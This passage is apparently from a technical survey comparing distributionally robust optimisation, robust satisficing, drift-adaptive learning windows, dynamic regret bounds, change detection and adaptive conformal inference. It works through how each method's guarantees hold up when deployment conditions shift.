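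Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) derive the matching radius for a related setting in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*. If k falls by b for each unit the target is relaxed, the radius is 1/b. They add that the correspondence can fail when several constraints are uncertain at once.

With only systems A and B to choose from, raising DRO's radius or robust satisficing's target eventually moves the choice from A to B. DRO switches at a radius of 0.041, and robust satisficing switches at a target of 0.385%. In practice, the methods differ in how a developer turns an uncertain forecast into a radius or a target, and in what happens when the forecast is wrong.

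### Three bounds on the loss in deployment

Besides the bounds for ordinary training and DRO described earlier, Li and colleagues (August 2026) prove one for robust satisficing. All three limit the excess loss in deployment, meaning a decision's expected loss minus the lowest that any available decision could achieve there. Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment distributions, and L, as before, limits how fast the loss can change. The robust methods add a penalty for caution to the term for the shift:

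| Method | Shift term | Penalty for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | L × W | None |
| DRO | L × distance from the deployment distribution to the ambiguity set | The most that the loss of the best decision for training can rise within the set |
| Robust satisficing | k × W | ε |

The tolerance ε is the amount by which the target exceeds the lowest loss achievable on the training data. All three bounds also contain:

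- The lowest achievable loss in training minus the lowest achievable loss in deployment. It is the same for every method and can be negative.
- A statistical error that shrinks like 1/√n with n training examples. Its constants are larger for the robust methods, and there it also includes L times the greatest distance between any two situations.

With unlimited data, the proof of the satisficing bound has two steps. The constraint holds for every distribution, including the one in deployment, so the expected loss there is at most τ + k × W. Replacing τ with the lowest training loss plus ε, and subtracting the lowest achievable loss in deployment, gives the bound.

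DRO therefore reduces the distance that enters the bound, while robust satisficing reduces how much loss each unit of distance can add. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) proved that k is never larger than L. The best decision on the training data already meets the target, and its loss rises by at most L per unit of distance, so k = L always satisfies the constraint. The paper's own bound for deployment had a statistical error that shrank very slowly with sample size when the data had many dimensions. The bound also only got worse as the tolerance grew, so it was no reason to choose a large tolerance.

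### An example with one number

Li and colleagues illustrate the bounds with the loss |1 − xz|, for which L is 1. The decision x lies between 0 and 1, and the situation z is always 1 in training. If z always equals some other value a in deployment, the shift has size |a − 1|.

Ordinary training picks x = 1, where the training loss is zero. DRO with a radius of 0.5 also picks x = 1, because its worst-case loss, 1 − x + 0.5x, is lowest when x is as large as possible. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 allows a training loss of 0.6 and picks x = 0.4, which reduces k from 1 to 0.4.

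The lowest training loss is zero, so adding the shift term to the penalty gives a ceiling on the loss itself:

| Value of z in deployment | Size of shift | Ordinary training: loss (ceiling) | DRO: loss (ceiling) | Robust satisficing: loss (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.2 (0.5) | 0.52 (0.68) |
| 4 | 3 | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 0.6 (1.8) |
| −2 | 3 | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 1.8 (1.8) |

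Robust satisficing does worst for the small shift because it gave up accuracy for protection it didn't need. It does much better for the large shifts, overtaking the other two once z has risen by about 0.43 or fallen by 1.

This example doesn't show that robust satisficing is the better method. r = 0.5 and ε = 0.6 weren't derived from the same forecast, and DRO makes the ordinary decision here at any radius below 1. At a radius of exactly 1, every x has the same worst-case loss, so x = 0.4 is also a DRO solution, as expected from the family of solutions the two methods share.

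The first row also shows that comparing bounds can mislead. Ordinary training and DRO produced the same decision and the same loss, but DRO's upper bound is two and a half times as high.

### Giving both methods the same forecast

For a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues convert the same partial information into a radius and a target.

Suppose the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. The developer sets DRO's radius to that size and the satisficing target to the worst loss that the ordinary decision could suffer within that radius. DRO's ambiguity set then contains the deployment distribution, so its shift term is zero, while the satisficing bound still contains k × W. Because the two methods' penalties are equal up to statistical error, this extra term makes the bounds favour DRO.

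Now suppose the developer knows the direction and has to guess the size. The radius is the distance to the guessed distribution, and the target is the loss that the ordinary decision would have under it. DRO's penalty is then at least as large as that of robust satisficing, up to statistical error, because DRO prepares for the worst distribution at that distance while the target reflects only the guessed one. Robust satisficing also has the smaller shift term, and therefore the better bound, if:

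guessed distance ÷ true distance ≤ 1 − k/L

If k is half of L, for example, the guess has to be at most half the true distance.

Applying these rules to systems A and B, with a routine and a novel task counting as one unit apart, gives:

| Guessed rise in novel share | Target | DRO picks | Robust satisficing picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.373% | A | A |
| 0.03 | 0.412% | A | B |
| 0.05 | 0.490% | B | B |

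If the developer guesses 0.03 and is right, DRO's choice, A, does slightly better than robust satisficing's choice, B (0.412% against 0.436%). If the novel share rises by 0.30 instead, A fails on 1.47% of tasks and B on 0.90%, so only the developer who used robust satisficing stays within the 1% limit. Here k is 0.0167 and L is 0.039, so the condition holds once the true rise is at least 0.053, but B is already better from 0.041 onwards. The condition is sufficient for a better bound, but a method can have the lower loss without meeting it.

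With a guess of 0.02, robust satisficing doesn't help because the target is too strict for B. A very low guess can therefore lead to a poor choice with either method.

If the guess is right or too high, DRO's shift term is zero but its penalty may be larger, so the bounds do not show which method is better. But when the shift is in the worst possible direction for the ordinary decision, the penalties are about equal, and DRO has the better bound if the guess is right, too high or only slightly too low. An adversary would try to cause such a shift. Li and colleagues warn against choosing a huge radius because many real shifts go in other directions, where the extra caution brings no benefit.

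### What happened in the simulations

Li and colleagues first simulated a shop that stocks two products. Average demand is 50 units for each, and the shop can stock 105 units in total. Each unsold unit costs the shop 1, and each unit of demand it can't meet costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. Only average demand shifts.

When the methods were given only the size of the shift, DRO had lower losses overall than robust satisficing across 500 random directions. Robust satisficing generally did worse than ordinary training, and its losses grew with the size of the shift.

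When the methods knew the direction, the true shift was 16 and the guesses ranged from a third of that to four times as much. The results depended on which product's demand rose:

- If it was mainly the second product, both robust methods could improve on ordinary training when the guess was far too low, and robust satisficing could beat DRO. When the guess was too high, DRO did better.
- If it was mainly the first product, DRO stayed close to ordinary training for small guesses. Robust satisficing deteriorated quickly as the guess grew, and DRO also became worse when the guess was far too high.

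Both methods tend to move stock towards the second product, whose shortages cost more. That is the wrong response when demand rises for the first. The direction of the shift affects each method only through one number, the target for robust satisficing and the radius for DRO, so both still protect against shifts in every direction. A developer who knew the direction could do better by protecting only against shifts in that direction.

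The other simulation had ten shops with an average demand of 20 each. Units ordered in advance cost 5, 10 or 20, and emergency orders cost 30. Demand rose by a total distance of 4, or about 1.3 units per shop if spread evenly, which is small next to the usual variation of about 7. When the guess was far too low, robust satisficing had lower average costs than DRO. When the guess was too high, DRO did worse than ordinary training at an advance price of 5, because its orders were so large, but it could do better than robust satisficing at a price of 20. In the most expensive 5% of cases, robust satisficing did better for most guesses and prices. A repeat with a true shift of 3 gave broadly similar results.

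Robust satisficing can be the safer choice when the size of the shift is seriously underestimated, but the shop's results show that knowing the direction does not guarantee this. All of these tests involved stock planning with simulated demand, so they provide little evidence about neural networks.

### When an adversary moves the learner's choices

*Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023) also tests what happens when the radius is wrong. A learner repeatedly chooses an action while the distribution of circumstances differs from the one it was given. In one artificial problem, DRO met the target only when its radius equalled the true shift, and missed it when the radius was three times too large or three times too small. Robust satisficing met the target without being given a radius. However, the problem was set up so that only the robust satisficing action could reach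 the target.

They also simulated insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes who misjudge the carbohydrates in their meals. A DRO learner could do better than robust satisficing when it knew the exact size of the shift, but it did worse when its estimate was too low or too high. Here a target is easier to set than a radius, because a doctor can name a safe range of blood glucose (102.5 to 122.5 mg/dl in the simulation) more easily than a distribution of errors in counting carbohydrates.

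Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025), in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, study an adversary who moves the learner's chosen input by up to an unknown distance. They compare two versions of the goal:

- Minimise the fragility over all possible moves. The guaranteed reward falls steadily as the move gets larger.
- Maximise the distance within which the reward always meets the target. This is close to info-gap, and it guarantees nothing beyond that distance.

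They connect the two versions with an exponent p, which limits the shortfall below the target to at most (k × distance)^p. An exponent of 1 gives the first version, and the solution approaches that of the second as p grows. For systems A and B with a target of 0.4%, raising the exponent from 1 to 2 changes the selection from B to A, so the choice of exponent can also decide which system a developer releases.

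The total shortfall of the fragility version grows with the sum of the adversary's moves. Saday and colleagues prove that in some problems no algorithm can avoid this growth. The second version avoids it, but only if the adversary always stays within the largest distance that any action can tolerate.

In a test where this condition held, the second version consistently met the target, while a robust method whose radius was half or four times the true value kept missing it. When the adversary was stronger and no action could guarantee the target, every method kept falling short, and an exponent of 2 did best. In a new insulin simulation, with carbohydrate errors equivalent to about two slices of bread, the robust method with the correct radius did best, but both versions of robust satisficing beat it when its radius was wrong.

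### Measuring shifts by forecast errors

Zhao and colleagues (September 2026) replace the distance between distributions with a conformal score, which measures how far an outcome is from a model's forecast. The forecasting model can be a black box. Their method requires the loss from a decision to exceed the target by at most k times the score, for every possible outcome.

If about 95% of past cases that the model did not train on have scores no higher than η, then the cost of the next decision is at most τ + k × η with a probability of at least 95%. This bound applies to a single outcome, whereas the original method limits only an average. Zhao and colleagues also show that, under their conditions, k equals the increase in worst-case cost from protecting against one more unit of score. A developer can use this to see how much a higher level of reliability would add to the worst-case cost.

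Centring the problem on a forecast helped in a simulation of choosing items within a budget. With 40 past samples and no forecast, the original method often found no decision that met a strict target. The conformal version usually found one and came closer to the best possible result.

The probability guarantee requires the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If conditions drift after the past cases were collected, η may be too small for the 95% guarantee to hold. The inequality with k remains true for any outcome, but nobody then knows how large the score will be.

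Zhao and colleagues' other certificate bounds the chance of exceeding the target by a chosen amount. It assumes that cases are drawn independently from one distribution, and it includes an allowance for sampling error. With 1,000 past cases and 95% confidence, this allowance alone is 3.9 percentage points, far too large to certify that a disaster is rare.

### Choosing a target below the safety limit

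A developer has to set the target below the safety limit, because robust satisficing lets the loss exceed the target as the shift grows. Suppose the limit is 1% and the target is 0.5%. B's ceiling, 0.5% + 0.016s, stays within the limit until the novel share has risen by about 0.32. This is slightly conservative, since B can tolerate a rise of 0.36. A target that is too strict may rule out the more robust system, as 0.3% does with B. A target of 2% would give B a fragility of zero, because B never fails on more than 2% of tasks, but it would not guarantee a lower failure rate than that.

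The choice of allowed shifts matters as much here as it does for DRO. If we allow any change within a given total variation distance, and not just a change in the mix of tasks, the fragilities at a target of 0.5% are 0.998 for A and 0.999 for B. A now looks very slightly better, and the ceiling for either system reaches 1% at a shift of only about 0.005. The ceiling is again slightly cautious, because A is certain to stay within the limit for shifts up to about 0.007 and B up to about 0.006.

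Li and colleagues assume that losses are bounded and smooth and that situations lie within a bounded space. They expect that the bounded-space assumption could be relaxed, and their own simulations violate it. The robot that fails suddenly at 50 °C violates smoothness, but its fragility is only 0.033 per degree because the jump is 30 degrees away from the test conditions. The ceiling τ + k × W follows directly from the constraint and does not require smoothness if the test distribution is known exactly. Li and colleagues use smoothness in their proof to extend the result to a limited sample.

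B's ceiling still rises with the size of the shift, which is unknown. It reaches 1% after about 32 weeks if the novel share rises by 0.01 a week, but after just over three weeks if the share rises by 0.1 a week.

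## Can a learner adapt to change without being told its speed?

The robust methods described so far choose a system once, before release, and their guarantees weaken as conditions become less like those in testing. A system that keeps learning during deployment can adapt to the change, but its designer has to decide how much past data to use. Recent cases resemble the present, but there are few of them, and older cases may no longer be relevant.

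Suppose a learner uses the latest w cases, and the distribution moves by at most Δ per case. Ignoring constants, its error is about:

1/√w + wΔ

The sampling error shrinks as the window w grows, but the drift error increases, because the oldest case in the window may come from a distribution up to wΔ away from the present one. The best window is (2Δ)^(−2/3), which gives an error of about 1.9 × Δ^(1/3).

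| Drift per case | Best window | Error with 63 cases | Error with 1,357 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63 | 0.19 | 1.38 |
| 0.00001 | 1,357 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

These errors are differences between probabilities, so a bound of 1.38 is useless. A learner that assumes slow drift and meets fast drift therefore has no guarantee at all, while the opposite mistake triples the error. (The slower drift equals 0.01 a week for a system that handles 1,000 tasks a week. The faster one equals 0.1 a week for a system that handles 100.)

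### Doubling the window

Research in the 1990s established that an error of order Δ^(1/3) is achievable and that nobody can do better if Δ is all they know about the drift, but the algorithms needed Δ as an input. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, removed this requirement. Given T past cases, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with a window of r = 1, the latest case.
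2. It estimates the quantities of interest, such as the error rate of every candidate rule, once from the latest r cases and once from the latest 2r. It then finds the largest difference between the two sets of estimates.
3. If that difference is at most 4S(r), it doubles r and returns to step 2. S(r) is a limit on the sampling error and shrinks roughly like 1/√r.
4. If the difference is larger, or if there are fewer than 2r cases, it stops and learns from the latest r.

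For classifiers, the algorithm can do step 2 without checking every rule. It reverses the right answers in the newer half of the 2r cases and looks for the rule with the fewest errors on the whole set. If nothing has changed, a rule that does well on the older half does badly on the reversed half, so its two error rates add up to about 1. If a rule's total is much lower, the two halves differ.

Let D(r) be the largest distance between the present distribution and any distribution in the latest r cases, measured by the largest difference it makes to any of the quantities of interest. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times:

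min over r ≤ T of { C₁/√r + D(r) + C₂√(log(log(r + 1)/δ)/r) }

C₁ and C₂ depend on how complex the set of candidate rules is. Apart from the constant and a tiny logarithmic term, this is the bound a learner would get by choosing the best window with full knowledge of the drift.

The result is surprising because each moment supplies only one case, so nobody can measure how far the distribution moved from one case to the next. But the algorithm only has to decide whether a longer window would help. Doubling the window from the latest r cases to the latest 2r lowers the sampling error by a known amount and raises the drift error by at most the distance between the two windows' average distributions. The algorithm can estimate that distance because both windows contain at least r cases. If the estimate is small, doubling does not raise the upper bound on the total error. If it is large, some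 distribution in the latest 2r cases differs from the present one by more than S(r), so D also exceeds S(r) for every longer window.

The bound depends on how far past distributions are from the present one, regardless of how much the distribution moved in between. In one of Mazzetto and Upfal's examples, the correct answers for two tiny groups of inputs flip back and forth. The distribution moves by Δ at every step but is never more than Δ from the present one. A learner that relies only on the drift rate uses about Δ^(−2/3) cases and guarantees an error of order Δ^(1/3). The doubling algorithm can use the whole history, and with enough data its guarantee approaches order Δ. For Δ = 0.001, the guaranteed error approaches 0.001 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants.

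They also prove a matching lower bound for classifiers. For any limits on D(r) that allow a small enough error, every algorithm has some sequence of distributions within those limits on which, with probability at least 1/8, its error is at least a constant fraction of the upper bound.

### Limits of the window method

The constants are large. If an operator wants to estimate the share of novel tasks with 95% confidence, standard constants are C₁ = 0.5 and C₂ ≈ 0.71, and the threshold 4S(r) is still 0.51 at r = 1,024. But the latest r tasks make up half of the latest 2r, so the estimates from these two windows can never differ by more than 0.5. With enough data, the algorithm therefore always extends its window past the latest 1,024 tasks, even if all of those are novel and all the earlier ones were routine. If the share rises steadily by 0.00001 per task, the algorithm stops at 32,768 tasks,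 although the best window is about 1,357. Its estimate then lags the true share by about 0.16. An operator could lower the threshold, but then the proof would no longer apply.

The learner also can't calculate its error bound, because D(r) is unknown. If the distribution changed completely just before the latest case, the only window without drift error contains one case, and the bound is useless. This is the problem of the two worlds again, since the learner can't detect the change from the earlier data.

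The proof also assumes that the cases are independent and, for classifiers, that the learner has the right answer for each one. For many kinds of model, finding the rule with the fewest errors is too slow. Mazzetto and Upfal show that an approximation within a factor α still works, but weakens the guarantee by a factor of up to about α².

The original method requires a bound on the sampling error before any data are collected. To estimate how often each of k outcomes occurs, for example, it requires the value of k. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, points out that this makes little sense for an online shop whose range of products keeps changing. The improved algorithm estimates the sampling error from the data and compares each new window with the earlier ones it has kept. It works even if new outcomes appear or the number of possible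 outcomes is infinite. It can also give a much tighter bound. If a shop has 10,000 products but almost all sales come from 100 of them, the sampling error is closer to √(100/r) than to √(10,000/r), which is ten times as large.

### Dynamic regret

The window method concerns the error at one moment. Another approach adds up the losses over the whole deployment. At each step t, the learner chooses a decision w_t, such as a set of model parameters, and then sees a loss function f_t, which gives the loss of every possible decision at that step. Its dynamic regret against a comparison sequence u₁, …, u_T is:

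Σ f_t(w_t) − Σ f_t(u_t)

The comparison sequence could be the best decision at each step, or any other sequence. Its path length P is the sum of the distances between successive decisions u_t. (Webb and colleagues used "path length" for the movement of the distribution, but here it means the movement of these decisions.)

A simple learner is online gradient descent. After every step, it moves its decision in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the move. If the decisions lie in a bounded region and the losses have bounded slopes, the regret is at most about:

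(1 + P)/η + ηT

A low rate cannot keep up with a moving target, while a high one overreacts to every loss. The best rate is √((1 + P)/T), and the bound is then 2√(T(1 + P)). For T = 10,000 steps, the bounds are:

| Learning rate | Regret bound if P = 0 | Regret bound if P = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 10,100 |
| 0.1 | 1,010 | 2,000 |

If each loss is between 0 and 1, the regret can't exceed 10,000, so the lower rate guarantees nothing when P = 99.

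In *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits*, Rumi, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2026) describe how the regret bound improved. In 2003, Zinkevich showed that gradient descent has regret of order (1 + P)√T. In 2016, Yang and colleagues reduced this to √(T(1 + P)), but their algorithm had to know P. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better in general and achieved the same bound without knowing P.

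A learner that doesn't know P usually runs many learning rates in parallel. For T = 10,000 and decisions at most one unit apart, P is less than 10,000, so the best rate is between 0.01 and 1. Eight copies of gradient descent, with rates 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1.28, cover this range. One of these rates is always between half the best rate and the best rate, so its bound is at most 25% above the bound for the best rate.

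The learner plays a weighted average of the eight copies' decisions. After each step, it works out the loss each copy would have had and reduces the weights of the copies that did badly. For convex losses, the loss of the weighted average decision is no more than the weighted average of the copies' losses. By the standard analysis, the mixture's total loss over the 10,000 steps is at most about 100 more than the best copy's. Doubling T adds only half a copy on average, so guessing P takes few extra copies.

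### When the learner sees only its own result

Running copies in parallel requires knowing how every copy would have performed, but often a learner sees only the loss of the decision it took. Researchers call this bandit feedback. For example, an operator who sends each task to either system A or system B sees only how the chosen system performed.

This is slow because failures are rare. When the novel share is 0.05, A fails on 0.295% of tasks and B on 0.385%. The operator would need about 34,000 tasks from each to be reasonably sure which is better from outcomes alone. At 1,000 tasks a week, collecting them would take over a year, but A's guarantee lasts only 18 weeks if the novel share rises by 0.01 a week.

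Rumi and colleagues showed how to combine copies of an algorithm under bandit feedback when decisions are vectors of any size and losses are linear. Each copy uses a different guess at S, the number of times the comparison sequence changes. The guesses are 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so a million steps need only about 21 copies. At each step, the learner picks one copy at random, plays its decision and passes the result only to that copy. Each copy's total loss is guaranteed never to exceed that of the zero decision by more than a constant, so copies with bad guesses do little harm.

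The regret is of order √(d(1 + S)T), up to logarithms, where d is the number of dimensions. This is the best possible rate, and earlier algorithms for this problem achieved it only if they knew S. It is still unknown whether an algorithm can achieve the best rate for path length, P, without knowing P. This matters for gradual drift, because a comparison sequence that moves slightly at every step has S close to T, which makes the bound uninformative even if P is small.

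The result has two other restrictions. The comparison sequence must not depend on the learner's random choices, although the losses may. The decisions must also have no size limit. Rumi and colleagues explain that a learner without such a limit can recover earlier losses by making large, risky bets, which is much more suitable for an abstract betting problem than for a robot.

### When the scale of the losses is unknown

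Ordinary gradient descent also needs to be given limits on how steep the losses can be and how far away the best decision can be. Cutkosky and Boahen (2017), in *Online Learning Without Prior Information*, proved that a learner without either limit can perform extremely badly, even compared with a fixed decision u.

Suppose the decision is a single number w and the loss is g × w, where the slope g has been −1 at every step so far. Larger decisions have done better, and a learner that had played u at each of the t steps would have gained ut. Suppose the real learner promises that its regret against every u is at most:

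c|u|√t × log(|u|t + 1)

If u is chosen so that log(ut) is about √t/(2c), the promised regret against u is at most about ut/2. The learner must therefore have gained at least ut/2, or half of e^(√t/(2c)), so its decisions have to grow exponentially in √t. An adversary waits until they are huge and then sends a single large slope in the opposite direction.

Cutkosky and Boahen's theorem says that for any k > 0 and any algorithm there are arbitrarily long sequences, and some u, on which the regret is at least:

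kL|u|√T × log(T|u| + 1) + (L/(T − 1)) × e^(√(T − 1)/(8k))

Here L is the steepest slope in the sequence. With k = 1, the exponential term is about 27L after 10,000 steps and 1.8 million times L after 40,000. A larger k makes this term smaller but the first term bigger. Raising k enough to bring the exponential term below order T raises the first term to order T, so the average regret still does not shrink. Another parameter lowers the power of the logarithm but makes the exponential even steeper. Cutkosky and Boahen call the set of possible tradeoffs a frontier and give algorithms that reach every point on it.

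The penalty comes from the sudden jump in the slope. If the steepest slope so far grows only slowly, the algorithms keep the penalty small. The penalty disappears if the learner knows a limit on either the slopes or the distance to the best decision. A developer of a safety-critical system may know neither, since the first serious accident can be far worse than any earlier failure.

Cutkosky (2019), in *Artificial Constraints and Lipschitz Hints for Unconstrained Online Learning*, replaced the exponential penalty with a cubic one by limiting the learner's own decisions. In a simplified version, the learner never plays a number larger than √T, and G is the steepest slope:

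- The learner uses the steepest slope so far as its guess for the next one. A wrong guess costs at most about G times the largest decision, or G√T.
- If the best decision u is no larger than √T, the usual guarantee applies.
- If u is larger than √T, the regret is at most a constant plus G|u|T. Since T is then less than u², this is less than a constant plus G|u|³.

The total regret is of order G|u|³ + G(|u| + 1)√T, up to logarithms. This doesn't contradict the frontier, which applies only to algorithms whose regret grows almost in proportion to |u|. The cubic term doesn't grow with time, but it is a million times G if the best decision is 100 units away.

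Zhao, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning*, report that Cutkosky and Mhammedi reduced the penalty in 2024 to the order of |u|² + G². The 2026 algorithms also don't need to be told the smoothness of the losses, which limits how fast the slopes can change from one decision to another. The main term of their bound contains V instead of T. V is the sum of the squared changes in slope from one loss function to the next, measured at the comparison decision. V is small when the environment changes slowly, so the bound improves in that case without the algorithms being told the rate of change in advance.

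For a moving comparison sequence whose largest decision has size M, the main terms are √((M² + MP)V), a smoothness-dependent multiple of M² + MP, and G × P. All three still grow with the path length P, and V also grows when the losses keep changing.

### When an adversary decides when to switch

Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, studied a learner that chooses among K actions in each of T rounds and sees only its own loss. The best action switches S times. A learner that knows S can keep its regret to the order of √(SKT). No learner can achieve this for every S without knowing S if an adversary can time the switches according to what the learner has done. A learner that guarantees regret of order C√(KT) for one switch must sometimes suffer regret of order (S/C)√(KT) for S switches, once S is large compared with C².

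An algorithm in the same paper nearly matches this limit, with regret of order max(C, S/C) × √(KT) for any C the designer chooses. In units of √(KT), and ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Number of switches | C = 1 | C = 10 | S known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 400 | 40 | 20 |

C acts as a guess at √S, so the designer still has to guess how often conditions will change.

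In the proof, one action is reliably good and one of the others, chosen at random, is slightly better. To find the better one, the learner has to try actions that are worse than the reliable one. As soon as it has tried them often enough to identify the best, the adversary picks a new best action. The learner therefore does worse than the reliable action if it keeps searching, and worse than the sequence of best actions if it stops. Telling the learner about every switch doesn't help, because it still doesn't know which action is best.

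When conditions change independently of the learner's choices, as weather does, and the losses are random, learners can achieve √(SKT), up to logarithms, without knowing S. Rumi and colleagues' result also avoids the lower bound, because the comparison sequence doesn't react to the learner and the decisions have no size limit. Developers should therefore ask whether the people affected by a system will respond to it, as spammers do.

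### A change detector that never fires

In 2021, Wei and Luo published MASTER, a method that turns almost any learning algorithm for stable conditions into one for changing conditions. It runs copies of the algorithm over periods of different lengths and restarts them all when either of two tests indicates a change. According to its published analysis, MASTER does not need to be told how much or how often conditions change to be order-optimal, meaning that its regret grows as slowly as possible apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

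Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, looked at the constants. Both tests compare actual rewards with the algorithm's estimates. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so no difference can exceed 1. For a run of T steps, the thresholds are at least:

- first test: 54 × (log₂T + 1) × log T / √T
- second test: 18 × (log₂T + 1) × log T / √T

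For 100,000 steps, the two thresholds are about 35 and 12, so neither test can fire. Gerogiannis and colleagues put the minimum run length at 1.24 billion steps, where the first threshold falls to 1. By the same formula, the second test could fire from about 80 million steps, but only if the estimates were as wrong as possible. With Wei and Luo's own settings, even the simplest problem, a choice between two actions, needs at least 143 billion steps. MASTER's regret bound is also larger than T, and is therefore uninformative, for any run of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps.

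They then simulated a choice among five actions over 100,000 steps, with 4,000 runs for each setting. They compared MASTER with GLRklUCB, an algorithm that uses a standard statistical test for change. The table gives the average number of changes each one reported when the real changes were evenly spaced:

| Real changes | MASTER | GLRklUCB, larger changes | GLRklUCB, smaller changes |
|---|---|---|---|
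| 10 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 0 | 69 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 137 | 84 |

MASTER's regret was close to that of an algorithm that ignores the data and has a 5% chance of restarting at each step. The standard test did much better, but it also missed most changes when they were small or frequent.

*DARLING* (2026) traces an error in MASTER's regret analysis to a single lemma and expresses doubt that it can be easily fixed. The error invalidates the published proof, so nobody knows whether MASTER is order-optimal even for extremely long runs.

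### A remedy and its own conditions

One remedy, Detection Augmented Learning, first appeared in *DAL* (2025). *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended it to more kinds of problem. The method combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a standard change detector and a schedule of forced exploration, which makes the learner try a fixed set of actions from time to time. Without forced exploration, a learner that has settled on one action might never notice that another has become better. When the detector reports a change, the learner starts again from nothing.

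The method doesn't need the number, size or timing of the changes. For most of the problems studied, its regret is of order √((N + 1)T) for N changes, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the problem. The proof covers only abrupt changes separated by stable periods. It assumes that every change is large enough to detect and that the changes are far enough apart.

In tests on nine kinds of problem, with runs of 50,000 steps and an average of about 9, 76 or 660 changes, the method had lower regret than its competitors, though its lead narrowed when changes were frequent. However, the theorem doesn't apply to these tests. For a problem with ten forced actions, the theorem's schedule leaves about 165,000 steps between the starts of successive rounds of forced exploration, more than three times the length of the run. In problems with a finite number of actions, the version tested also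 monitored the results of the learner's ordinary choices, which probably explains much of its success.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also tested gradual random drift. They compared their method with WeightUCB, which gives recent data more weight, and gave WeightUCB the true amount of change in advance. With the slowest drift, WeightUCB had 3.4 times as much regret as their method in one problem and 7.3 times as much in another. With faster drift, WeightUCB did better in two of the three problems. Restarting works well when the world is nearly stable between restarts, but fast drift can make the learner's estimates outdated before the detector has enough evidence. A developer who doesn't know the drift rate can't tell beforehand which method will do better.

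### Which parameters are gone?

"Parameter-free" means that an algorithm doesn't need one particular number as an input. It usually needs others:

| Method | No longer needed | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling window (Mazzetto and Upfal) | Drift rate | A limit on sampling error, and independent past cases |
| Learning rates in parallel | Path length | Limits on decisions and slopes, and the loss of every copy |
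| Random choice of copy (Rumi and colleagues) | Number of switches | Linear losses, and decisions without a size limit |
| Artificial constraint (Cutkosky) | Scale of losses and distance to the best decision | Convex losses, and acceptance of the cubic penalty |
| Detection Augmented Learning | Number, size and timing of changes | A limit on noise, and changes that are detectable and far apart |

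The algorithm doesn't need to be told the amount of change, but its guarantee still depends on it. Dividing the bound 2√(T(1 + P)) by T bounds the average regret per step. If the comparison sequence moves by 0.01 per step, this bound stays near 0.2 however long the system runs. To promise an average of at most 0.02, a developer would have to show that the sequence moves by no more than about 0.0001 per step, which requires the same knowledge of the world that the algorithm was supposed to do without.

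A learner with low regret can also fail too often. If every task becomes novel, a learner that always picks system B has no regret compared with the best choice between A and B, but it fails on 2% of tasks, twice the permitted rate. Because regret is a total, an irreversible failure counts as just one more loss. Some other methods directly target a long-run error rate, for example by controlling coverage, the share of cases in which the true outcome lies inside the predicted set.

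When a developer doesn't know the drift rate, adaptive methods still have an advantage over a fixed window or a fixed learning rate. They perform nearly as well as the best setting for whatever change occurs, often with a small overhead. But the developer learns how well that best setting performed only after the change has happened.

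## What do long-run error guarantees and monitoring promise while conditions change?

Adaptive conformal inference controls the long-run error rate instead of regret, keeping it close to a chosen target however fast the world changes. But this guarantee covers only the average, so it allows long runs of consecutive errors. A developer can also certify a system once and then monitor it, but the certificate may stop being valid well before the monitor raises an alarm.

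### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction turns a model's forecast into a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Suppose the delivery robot forecasts how long each trip will take, and its operator has recorded the forecast errors on 99 past trips. The 90th smallest error is six minutes, so the operator reports each new forecast as a range of six minutes either way. If the trips are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being within six minutes.

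If roadworks make trips less predictable, the next trip is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Errors above six minutes may become common, but the range stays the same.

### A range that responds to its own misses

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the range grow after a miss and shrink after a hit. Instead of always using the error that 90% of past errors stay below, they use the one that a share 1 − α_t stay below. After each outcome they update α_t:

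α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, which they used in their experiments, each hit raises α_t by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0045. One miss cancels nine hits, so α_t can stay roughly level only if about one outcome in ten is a miss.

The proof has two steps:

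1. α_t cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set includes every possible outcome, so the next round is a hit and α_t rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so the next round is a miss and α_t falls.
2. Adding up all the updates shows that the number of misses in T rounds minus αT equals (α₁ − α_{T+1})/γ. Since α_{T+1} is bounded, this difference is too.

The observed error rate therefore differs from the target by at most:

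(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

If α₁ is 0.1, this is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 points after 10,000. The proof assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from, so it holds even if an adversary picks them.

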